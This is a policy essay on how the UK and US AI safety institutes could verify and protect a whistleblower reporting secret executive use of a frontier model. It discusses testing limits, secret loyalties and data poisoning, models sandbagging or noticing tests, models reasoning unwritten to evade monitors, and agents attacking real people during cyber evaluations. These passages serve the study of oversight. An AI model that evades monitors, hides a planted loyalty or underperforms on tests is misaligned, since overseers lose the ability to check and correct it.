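Section 40(2) exempts personal data about other people when its release would break data protection principles. It should cover the engineer's name and any detail that would identify her. Section 24 exempts information when national security requires it, subject to a public-interest test. It could well cover a warning about secret use of a frontier model to plan cyberattacks, but it would not cover one about secret use to prepare for a merger.

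The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) decides complaints about refusals and has recently accepted two of these exemptions in other settings. In ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Commissioner let the Home Office rely on section 41, among other grounds, to withhold information about a pilot of AI tools for asylum applications. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), AISI's former department successfully relied on section 24 to withhold information connected with the 2024 general election, but during the investigation it changed its mind about one part of the request and released that information. Neither case involved a whistleblower. The officials who promise a source secrecy may not be the ones who later decide what to release.

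The accused chief executive could also ask for the allegation under data protection law, which lets people request data about themselves, because an allegation about someone is that person's personal data. The Cabinet Office could leave out anything that would identify the engineer, unless she consented or it was reasonable to disclose it without her consent, but it would again have to know which details would identify her.

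A company could also ask a court to order AISI to name her. In *D v NSPCC* (1978), the House of Lords let a children's charity keep an informant's identity secret, by analogy with the rule that protects police informers. The charity had legal authority to bring proceedings to protect children. AISI has no comparable authority over developers, so a judge might not extend the rule to it.

### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

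Research on whistleblowers' behaviour gives some guidance on what would persuade them to come forward. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They recorded 58 facts about each case from interviews, news reports and academic sources.

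Only four of the 30 people in the sample sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the sample suffered retaliation, and at least four people received death threats. Half first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider. At least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported.

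People who stay anonymous seldom become famous, so the small number of them on a list of famous whistleblowers doesn't show that few whistleblowers want anonymity. Beri and Baker make this point and recommend an anonymous channel. They also acknowledge that every case in the sample involves someone who reported successfully. The sample therefore can't show how many people stayed silent or which protections would have changed their minds, and it probably can't show the retaliation rate among ordinary whistleblowers either.

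They also rely mostly on other research to argue for financial rewards. Money was a motive in eight of the 30 cases, although only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker cite experiments in which rewards increased reporting, and the record of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their tips. They would offer AI whistleblowers a similar share or more. AISI and CAISI impose no penalties, so they could not fund rewards this way.

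The evidence on staffing also comes from the SEC, which received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year. The team that sifts them reportedly has only 30 to 50 people, or roughly one person for every 500 to 800 tips. An institute that dealt with a handful of developers should receive far fewer useful reports, but a public form would also attract complaints about chatbots from people with no inside knowledge, which staff would still have to read.

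Beri and Baker also propose that an AI whistleblower office advise people who are distressed or unsure whether they have seen a violation. They cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems. An institute is badly placed to give such advice because it has an interest in keeping the developer's goodwill. It could refer people to independent lawyers or to a service such as Third Opinion, run by Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative. Third Opinion lets insiders put anonymous questions to outside experts without revealing confidential information.

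### NASA's confidential reports

The best-known example of a body without enforcement authority taking confidential reports comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System.

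A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of an unsafe event, with contact details on a separate strip. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call for more information. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy of the name. Before adding the account to a public database, the analysts remove or generalize details that could identify anyone, such as dates and company names. The system has received more than two million reports, recently roughly 100,000 a year, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

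The FAA gives people a reason to take part. If it finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspension as long as the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot has had no other violation in the previous five years. The returned strip proves that the report was on time. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows a lack of competence.

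NASA has no power to investigate the reports it receives. It can alert the FAA or a manufacturer to a hazard, but it cannot demand an airline's records or establish whether an account is true. The system still works because thousands of similar reports reveal a pattern even if some are wrong.

An institute could copy NASA's practice of calling reporters with questions before removing their names and returning the identification strip. The rest of the scheme would work poorly for a warning about misuse by a developer's leadership. Removing names hides a pilot among 100,000 reports, but a developer would recognise an account of its chief executive's missing logs however thoroughly an institute edited it. The immunity is for people who report their own mistakes, and the engineers have made none. NASA also passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the names still attached, so engineers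 reporting the most serious kind of leadership misuse would lose their confidentiality. A similar scheme would suit honest errors much better, such as an engineer forgetting to turn logging back on after a test.

### The two engineers write

Suppose the developer's published framework does promise to log internal use, so both engineers can report a suspected breach of Californian law. The London engineer writes to her MP and waits two weeks without a reply. Her colleague spends those two weeks finding a lawyer. They then contact the institutes on the same day, 16 days before the test.

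She writes to AISI's general address from a new email account on her own computer. In her first message, she says only that she works for a frontier developer and has information about undisclosed internal use of a model, and asks who can receive it in confidence. If AISI has an intake officer, the message reaches that person the same day. If it doesn't, she may have to explain herself to several strangers, any of whom might know people at her company.

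The officer replies with a written promise of confidentiality and a secure way to send files. Once the evidence arrives, the officer gives her a reference number and locks the original screenshots away. The officer then writes a one-sentence summary for anyone else who needs to know: a developer's senior staff used an unreleased model for several weeks with usage logging turned off. The summary leaves out the company's name, the dates and the message.

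Then the officer asks which details would point to her, how many people could have seen them, and who else she has told. She answers that the dates and the message would identify her almost at once, and asks AISI not to mention either to the company. For now, she also refuses to let AISI share her report with any other body. AISI has to respect these limits, although the dates and the message are the best evidence it has.

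In San Francisco the lawyer gives CAISI the same screenshots and confirms that the client works for the developer. The lawyer does not name him, because CAISI has an office in the same city and someone there might recognise him. Both reports rest on the same two screenshots and the same message, so if the engineers later allow the institutes to compare notes, the institutes may wrongly conclude that two witnesses have independently confirmed each other.

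## Checking the claim with the access an institute has

AISI and CAISI each have two screenshots and a message, and each expects to test the model in 16 days. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides the oversight of AI into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Developers give the institutes access mainly for auditing. Checking the engineers' warning requires investigating how people used a model, and testing the model can contribute very little to that.

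### What the testing agreements provide

The American agreements date from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute that later became CAISI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the memoranda as a framework for the institute's access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute would also do research with the companies, and it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to them.

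CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official account of the current terms. CAISI tests models before and after release, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI can run tests in classified facilities, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part.

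Access to a model without its safeguards is valuable for checking a warning about misuse by a developer's leaders, because the institute can see how much help an executive could get from an unfiltered copy. The visiting evaluators are both a help and a risk, because each of them might wonder why CAISI had suddenly added a test.

AISI's arrangements seem similar. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI tests leading systems before and after deployment. AISI also reports a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025, a collaboration with Microsoft from May 2026 on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that AISI has tested its Mythos 5 model with the cybersecurity safeguards turned off.

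Most of this access is tied to a release date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the June 2026 executive order also asks participating developers to offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before they first release them to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified measure of their cyber capabilities. But a company can use a model internally for weeks or months before the government gets access. In the running case, the three weeks of unlogged use were over before either institute was due to see the model.

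A test can also be delayed for reasons unrelated to the developer. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). It withdrew the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests to improve its security after AI agents it was testing took action against real people during a cyber evaluation. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If an employee had warned AISI in September about a model's hacking skills, they might have had to wait for AISI to test the model.

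### What the agreements may leave out

The full texts of the agreements do not appear to be public. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website detailing the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that in September the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August. AISI publishes much more, but The New York Times found that it also keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

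Nothing in NIST's two announcements suggests that CAISI may examine internal deployment, read usage logs or interview a developer's staff. The 2026 agreements do "support information-sharing", which is a broad phrase, so an unpublished clause could give CAISI some of this access, but probably not to the logs of a chief executive's staff. Developers have little reason to offer those logs and can refuse to, because the agreements are voluntary.

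Developers have better reasons to be careful with information about training. An institute could check a developer's claims much more thoroughly if it knew what data the company had used and what the company's internal tests had found. But a competitor or a foreign government would also want that information, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

AISI has come closest to internal deployment in its work on monitors. A monitor is a system, often another AI model, that watches what a model does and flags anything suspicious. In July 2026 AISI described how its staff had attacked the internal monitors of frontier companies to find weaknesses. This must have taught AISI something about how those companies supervise their own use of AI. But such tests show only whether a monitor would flag suspicious behaviour, and don't give AISI access to records of what the companies' models have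 actually done.

The companies also publish some information about internal monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the new model's abilities, risks and test results, says that a monitor covers all internal use of Astra in which the model can operate tools, and that it alerts people who can stop the work. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors internal use and includes a section on the limitations.

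Both systems look mainly for a model that misbehaves, for example by sabotaging code or exceeding its permissions. Such a monitor might not flag a model that helps a chief executive find out which directors are in debt, because the model may be doing exactly what its user asked. Somebody at the company also decides which accounts the monitor covers.

Published statements like these are still useful to an institute. If a developer has said that it monitors all internal use, a screenshot of an account with monitoring turned off contradicts that statement. An official can make this comparison in an afternoon without contacting the company.

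Outside auditors may eventually see more than the institutes do. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House in December 2026 to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor could ask for the usage logs that an institute never sees, but the company will presumably negotiate what its auditor may look at.

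### Which allegations a test can confirm

An allegation that a model has a dangerous capability is the easiest to test, because testers can ask the model to do the dangerous thing in a safe setting. AISI has a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The New York Times reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much more quickly. If an employee says that a new model can do this and the model does it, the claim is largely settled. A failure is less conclusive because the model might succeed with more computing power, which AISI has found changes its measurements.

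An institute can also easily confirm that a model's safeguards are weak, but this does little to show that the developer has been unusually careless. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that testers could get around the safeguards of every system AISI had tested. The time it takes is more informative. Between one generation of models and the next, the time AISI's staff needed to find a general way around a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. An employee's claim that executives had quietly weakened the safeguards would look credible if AISI's testers got through in ten minutes.

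A secret loyalty is much harder to find, because the model behaves normally until something triggers it. Even so, Jordan Taylor of AISI, giving a personal view, wrote in May 2026 that testers can usually find hidden goals built into a model, provided the model is in some sense aware of them. Taylor also thought that such goals might be unusually easy to find today. A loyalty that executives want to keep secret is probably harder to find than one that researchers have planted for an experiment, especially if the executives know the testers' methods.

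People might plant such behaviour by corrupting a model's training data. In October 2025, AISI reported work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which suggested that this may be easier than researchers had believed.

Developers assess this risk too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains that this category covers engineering by humans as well as by AI models, so it would include a secret loyalty. The claim may well be right, but a company's own assessment is least useful when the suspects run the company.

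Testers cannot find out about executives' secret use of a model by asking it what the chief executive's staff did. A model retains nothing from earlier conversations unless the developer trains on them or stores them and supplies them again.

| Allegation | Could a test confirm it? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous capability | Often | Whether it does the task when testers ask, preferably without safeguards |
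| The safeguards are weak | Often | How quickly testers get past them, compared with other models |
| The developer sent testers a weaker model | Sometimes | Whether testers can compare it with the model in use |
| Someone trained in a secret loyalty | Sometimes | Whether testers know the trigger or can see the training data |
| A few executives have an unfiltered copy | Hardly ever | Records of who can use which copy |
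| Executives used the model for a secret purpose | Hardly ever | Usage logs, messages and witnesses |

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Even a good test cannot check an insider's warning if it is run on the wrong model. Developers save many versions during training and build different products from the same version by adding instructions and filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. A tester with access only to Fable could badly underestimate how much Mythos could help a user carry out a cyberattack.

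Anthropic is open about this difference, but a dishonest executive would hide it and could send an institute a version of the model from before someone trained in the loyalty, or one with all its filters in place. The institute's report would then mislead readers about the company, even if it described the tested model accurately.

A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a model's file, can show whether two copies of a model are the same. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, so two files with the same hash contain the same model. An institute could ask a developer to record the hash of every version its staff use, and to supply the hash of the version it submits for testing.

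Identifying a model by a code calculated from its file has two weaknesses. A tester who uses the model over the internet never has the file, and so must trust the developer to calculate the code honestly. AISI used OpenAI's ordinary customer interface for at least some of its work on GPT-6 Astra, and complained that summaries of the model's reasoning were often missing. The code also covers only the model file. Executives could run the same file with different instructions or without filters, and the code would still match.

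After a release, the institute can put the same questions to the public version and look for large differences. Some differences have innocent causes, since developers keep improving a model until release. A model can also deliberately underperform during a test, which from the outside looks much the same as being less capable. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting this.

None of these checks can be run on a version that exists only inside the company. It would be a mistake for an official to ask the London engineer to put a few test questions to the internal model and send back the answers. She would probably be breaking the company's rules on computer use, and she would leave a new record with her name on it.

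### AISI's record, and why its work is getting harder

AISI is good at using the access it gets to find problems. Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI does part of its work in classified settings, and the administration has stopped it from publishing assessments, so it may have told the companies about problems that never reached a system card. Still, an employee choosing between the two has only AISI's public record to judge.

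The GPT-6 Astra system card shows in more detail what AISI can do in a limited time. AISI ran four sets of tests that bear on how well people could monitor the model, and found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. In particular, Astra could do far more reasoning without writing it down. AISI estimated that, without writing down its reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems equivalent to 31 minutes' work about half the time, compared with less than four minutes' work for the previous model. However, some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

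AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. Although OpenAI was cooperating, AISI also ran short of time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with tools. A developer's own staff often use such a model this way.

Other models show a similar trend. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening in the models AISI tested before release, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains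 that developers commonly use one AI agent to check another's actions and written reasoning. This works less well as models put less of their reasoning into words.

Models are also getting better at noticing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result. It might have behaved better than it otherwise would, or just differently. Until somebody measures this, a clean result deserves less confidence than it would have a year or two ago.

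These trends matter most for an allegation that a model is secretly loyal to someone, because the evidence is in the model's behaviour. They matter less for an allegation that executives are secretly using a model, because a log of what people typed stays readable even if the model writes little about its own reasoning. As models get harder to read, an institute will probably have to rely more on records and on people.

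### How much a test result should change the estimate

Suppose an institute receives a warning that a model has a secret loyalty, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the warning is true. Its test detects 60 per cent of real cases and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of models that have no secret loyalty. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Out of 1,000 warnings of the same quality, about 100 would be true, and the test would flag 60 of the models they concern. The other 900 would be false, and the test would wrongly flag 45 of those models. Of the 105 flagged models, 60 would have a secret loyalty, so a positive result raises the probability from 10 per cent to about 57 per cent.

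The test gives a clean result for the remaining 895 models. Of these, 40 have a secret loyalty that it missed, so a clean result lowers the probability to about 4.5 per cent. In general, if *p* is the probability before the test, *c* the share of real cases it catches and *f* the share of innocent models it flags, the probabilities afterwards are:

- after a hit: *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)
- after a clean result: *p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

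A hit that raises the probability of wrongdoing to 57 per cent would justify much more work, but it would be reckless to accuse anybody while there is still a 43 per cent chance that the company has done nothing wrong. Repeating the same test may not help much, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time could easily cause another. A different kind of test would help more. If it performed equally well and its errors were unrelated to those of the first test, a second hit would raise the probability to about 94 per cent.

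Now suppose the test catches only 5 per cent of real cases and still has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. It flags 5 of the 100 models with a secret loyalty and 45 of the 900 without one. The probability that a flagged model has a secret loyalty is then 10 per cent (5 out of 50), the same as before the test. A clean result also leaves the probability at 10 per cent (95 out of 950). Because the test flags models with and without a secret loyalty at the same rate, its result is not evidence for or against the allegation.

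| Share of real cases the test catches | Probability after a hit | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | About 57% | About 4.5% |
| 30% | 40% | About 7.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

*Every row starts from 10 per cent and assumes false alarms for 5 per cent of innocent models.*

The middle row shows what might happen if a model detected the test and hid its loyalty in half the cases where it would otherwise have revealed it. A clean result would then reassure the institute much less.

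The test's usefulness also depends on the starting probability. If an institute ran the 60 per cent test on a model about which nobody had complained, that probability might be 1 per cent. A hit would raise it only to about 11 per cent, so most hits would be false alarms. A credible warning raises the starting probability and makes the same test much more useful. This gives testers a good reason to welcome insiders, even if the testers can't investigate executives.

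Real error rates are hard to obtain. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) described a detector it had built to spot models cheating in its tests. Staff revised the detector several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by trying it on examples of cheating they had found by hand. They still described the results as lower bounds. A test for secret loyalties would need similar checks, but AISI presumably has no collection of real cases to try it on. It would have to build models with hidden loyalties itself and hope that they resembled what a dishonest executive would make.

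### The test in 16 days

AISI's intake officer has read the London engineer's evidence and puts the chance of misuse by leadership at 10 per cent. The model is due in 16 days, and a colleague suggests waiting for the test before doing anything else.

Waiting for the planned test would not help the officer check this allegation. The test measures whether the model can help with weapons and cyberattacks and how well its safeguards hold up. It might well find something alarming, but the result would be the same whether the chief executive's staff had been planning a merger or a coup. For this allegation it is the 5 per cent test, and the officer's estimate would still be 10 per cent whatever it found.

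The results could change how seriously AISI should take that 10 per cent. If the model is mediocre at everything dangerous, three weeks of secret use probably did limited harm. If it can break into a well-defended network by itself, a one-in-ten chance that somebody has been using it in secret is very worrying. The officer should ask to see the results, even though they cannot show whether anyone misused the model.

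The officer should also write down, before the test, that it has no bearing on the allegation. Otherwise, people might be tempted to quote a favourable report on the model. Months later, someone in the Cabinet Office who had heard a rumour about the company might find the report and conclude that AISI had investigated and cleared the company.

It is probably not worth also using AISI's access to the model to search for secret loyalties. The engineers have not alleged one, so the initial probability that one exists would be well below 10 per cent, and the search would take time from tests that AISI already struggles to finish. An unusual request could also alert the developer. If AISI wants to run such a search, it would be safer to include it in the standard tests for every company.

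The officer can make better use of the 16 days by comparing the screenshots with the logging promise in the developer's published framework, and by asking the London engineer how she took them and whether the original files still have their dates. AISI may employ somebody who used to work for the developer and would recognise the settings page, but the officer decides not to show it to that person because doing so could expose the engineer.

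CAISI can make the same comparison in San Francisco. A broken promise would strengthen the case that something improper happened, but only the developer's records or the chief executive's staff could show what the staff asked the model to do.

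## Questioning the developer and publishing findings

Neither institute can demand the records that would show whether the engineers' warning is right, so each has to ask for them. The developer may answer out of goodwill, or because a refusal would look bad if it became known. An institute therefore has to decide whom to ask, what to ask for, and whether it would disclose a refusal.

### What each step costs and gives away

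| Step | Cost to the developer | How the developer can refuse | Risk to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the safety team | A few hours' work | It calls the matter confidential or doesn't reply | Low if the question is routine |
| Question to the board | Directors' time, perhaps an outside investigation | The board passes the question to management | High if a director tells the chief executive |
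| Question to the chief executive | Almost nothing | The chief executive denies everything | Very high, because it warns the suspect |
| Extra tests | Engineers' time, perhaps a later release | It says the agreement doesn't cover them, or releases the model anyway | Low if every developer gets the same tests |
| Critical comment in the system card | Embarrassment in front of customers | It leaves the comment out | Low if the comment only lists missing information |
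| Public report | Bad press, questions from investors and legislators | It disputes the report and withholds its next model | High if the report mentions the accusation |
| End to cooperation | Loss of expert testing and of some public trust | It carries on without the institute | Moderate, because the company will look for a reason |

A developer that answers CAISI's questions dishonestly could be committing a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction faces up to five years in prison. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court read "jurisdiction" broadly enough to include an agency's official, authorised functions. Testing models is one of CAISI's functions, so an executive who lied to it about a model would face a real risk of prosecution. But nobody has to answer CAISI's questions,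 and a careful company lawyer would probably advise silence over a false denial. British law has no equally broad offence.

Extra tests put pressure on a company only if it is willing to wait for the results, and they would do little to check this warning.

The developer writes its own system card, so it can leave out an institute's criticism. AISI could ask every developer to include one standard sentence listing the information that AISI requested and did not get. A company that refused would be rejecting something its competitors had accepted. But the card appears only when the company releases the model, which could be months after the misuse.

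Ending cooperation is a poor threat because it would hurt AISI more than the company. AISI would lose access to the company's models, and the company could still release them. The company's employees would also have less reason to bring AISI a warning.

### When the accused is the chief executive

Here, writing to the chief executive would alert the suspect before anyone had secured the records, although it makes sense in most disputes with a company. The safety team is a better choice for a first question because its members already answer AISI's technical questions. But they ultimately report to the chief executive, may know nothing about the three weeks, and would probably mention an odd question to a manager.

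The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, can order staff to stop deleting records, and should do so even if the chief executive objects, because a company lawyer's client is the company, not the chief executive. In the running case, though, the company's lawyers may have wanted logging turned off, and AISI cannot find that out without asking them.

The board can dismiss a chief executive and hire outside lawyers to search the company's messages. AISI would do best to write to one director who does not work for the company and has no obvious ties to the chief executive. It should send the letter to the director's address outside the company, because company staff may be able to read mail sent to directors' company accounts. The letter should ask the director to secure the records before questioning anybody.

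A board that acts against management may still lose. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and can replace directors who oppose him. Writing to a director also reveals that there is an accusation, so AISI should get the source's consent first.

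### How developers have responded to requests without legal force

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight promises that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies, most of them in 2023. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them, using evidence each company had itself published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

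The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This promise is the most relevant to leadership misuse, because its indicators include a programme to detect insider threats and limits on which staff can access the weights. Such controls would make it harder for a small group to take an unfiltered copy. A zero doesn't prove that a company lacked these controls, since Wang and colleagues counted only published evidence and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. But the White House had not set up any way to monitor the promises, so the public could not tell which companies had kept this one.

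Requests to test models before release have had mixed results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and at first did not answer when a journalist asked whether it had shared the model with governments. It later told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it. That August, after 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a safety pledge it had made at a summit in Seoul, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company's models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI" and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Both statements can be true, but anyone who read only the second would probably assume that AISI tested the model before release. An institute should therefore ask a developer when something happened as well as whether it did.

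The British government did little in response. The minister Feryal Clark, who had no penalty to threaten companies with, said in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) that the government expected them to stand by the Seoul commitments and that AISI was having "ongoing discussions" with developers.

AISI had more trouble in September 2026, when Anthropic refused its request for the first time (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*) and then again within the month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By then the White House had asked for American officials to see new models first, and Stan quoted the reason as "Because they're American companies". Neither government's request was legally binding, and Anthropic seems to have followed the one from the government that could harm it more. When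 the White House relented in October, The Straits Times used a phrase people usually apply to rules, reporting that developers could now share models with AISI "without running afoul" of the administration.

Developers have also complied with more burdensome White House requests. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes the company's objection that this process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI also said that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but it complied shortly after the government had used export controls to force a rival's models off the market. Gold reports that OpenAI later released the model widely, as it had planned.

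The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, has apparently secured an even larger concession. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The administration then asked them to pause the work. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that did not mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

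Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that all three companies had paused. Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November. Anthropic had held off since October, which one source said had delayed it by nearly two months. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. If Reuters' sources are right, developers obeyed a disruptive request for weeks without telling the public, so a company's announcements are a poor guide to whether it has complied.

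These two cases do not show that developers would comply with an institute's request. The White House had just shown that it could take a model off the market, and the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research. AISI and CAISI have no similar leverage. The requests also concerned products and research, not misconduct by the executives who had to decide whether to comply. A chief executive who has secretly misused a model would have a personal reason to refuse, even if the company had good relations with the government.

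### Publishing as leverage

An institute that cannot punish a developer can still threaten to publish what it knows. The threat works only if the developer believes it, and the institute loses most of its leverage once it publishes.

AISI's threat to publish would be fairly believable, because its findings do reach the public, including some awkward ones. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people during AISI's cyber tests. The attacks embarrassed the institute as well as the two companies.

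CAISI is in a much weaker position. In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, says the pause was to last while the government carried out President Trump's new executive order on testing. Officials were also increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. The White House had already made CAISI delete its May announcement of new testing agreements, on the grounds that it would conflict with the coming order. Gold reports that CAISI then also had to stop communicating with the public and stay away from meetings with other agencies.

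CAISI could reasonably keep some results secret. A detailed report on which model helps most with making a pathogen would be useful to someone who wanted to make one. But CAISI could leave out such details and still publish how long a model's safeguards held, or whether the company had answered its questions.

Some administration officials objected instead that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the halt. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the decision had intensified a debate in Washington about who should assess powerful models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News.

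The halt seems to have outlasted the reason given for it. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, but ABC News reported in November that CAISI was still not publishing its research. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between the two sides. A developer that ignored a question from CAISI today would have little reason to worry that CAISI would tell the public.

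An institute that is free to publish still has to be careful with an insider's warning. It can report what a model can do from its own tests, without needing to expose anyone. But a report that a chief executive's staff turned off their logs would be based on two screenshots and a message. It would probably expose the engineers, and readers would assume a motive that nobody had established.

AISI could send every developer the same questions each year and publish a table of the answers. This could put some pressure on developers without accusing any of them, because no company would want to be the only one with a blank row. An employee who knew that a published answer was false would also have something specific to report, and in California that answer might violate the rule against false statements about catastrophic risk.

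### Why a 45-day deadline suits software better than people

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University cannot compel software companies to act, but it can put pressure on them by publishing their security flaws. When someone reports a flaw, the center tells the company and publishes the flaw 45 days after the report, whether or not the company has cooperated or has a fix ready. It makes exceptions, for example when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Because the deadline is standard, the company knows it in advance, and the center's staff don't have to decide each time whether to offend the company.

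This works partly because other experts can examine the software and confirm the flaw. The company can use the 45 days to fix it, and users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw.

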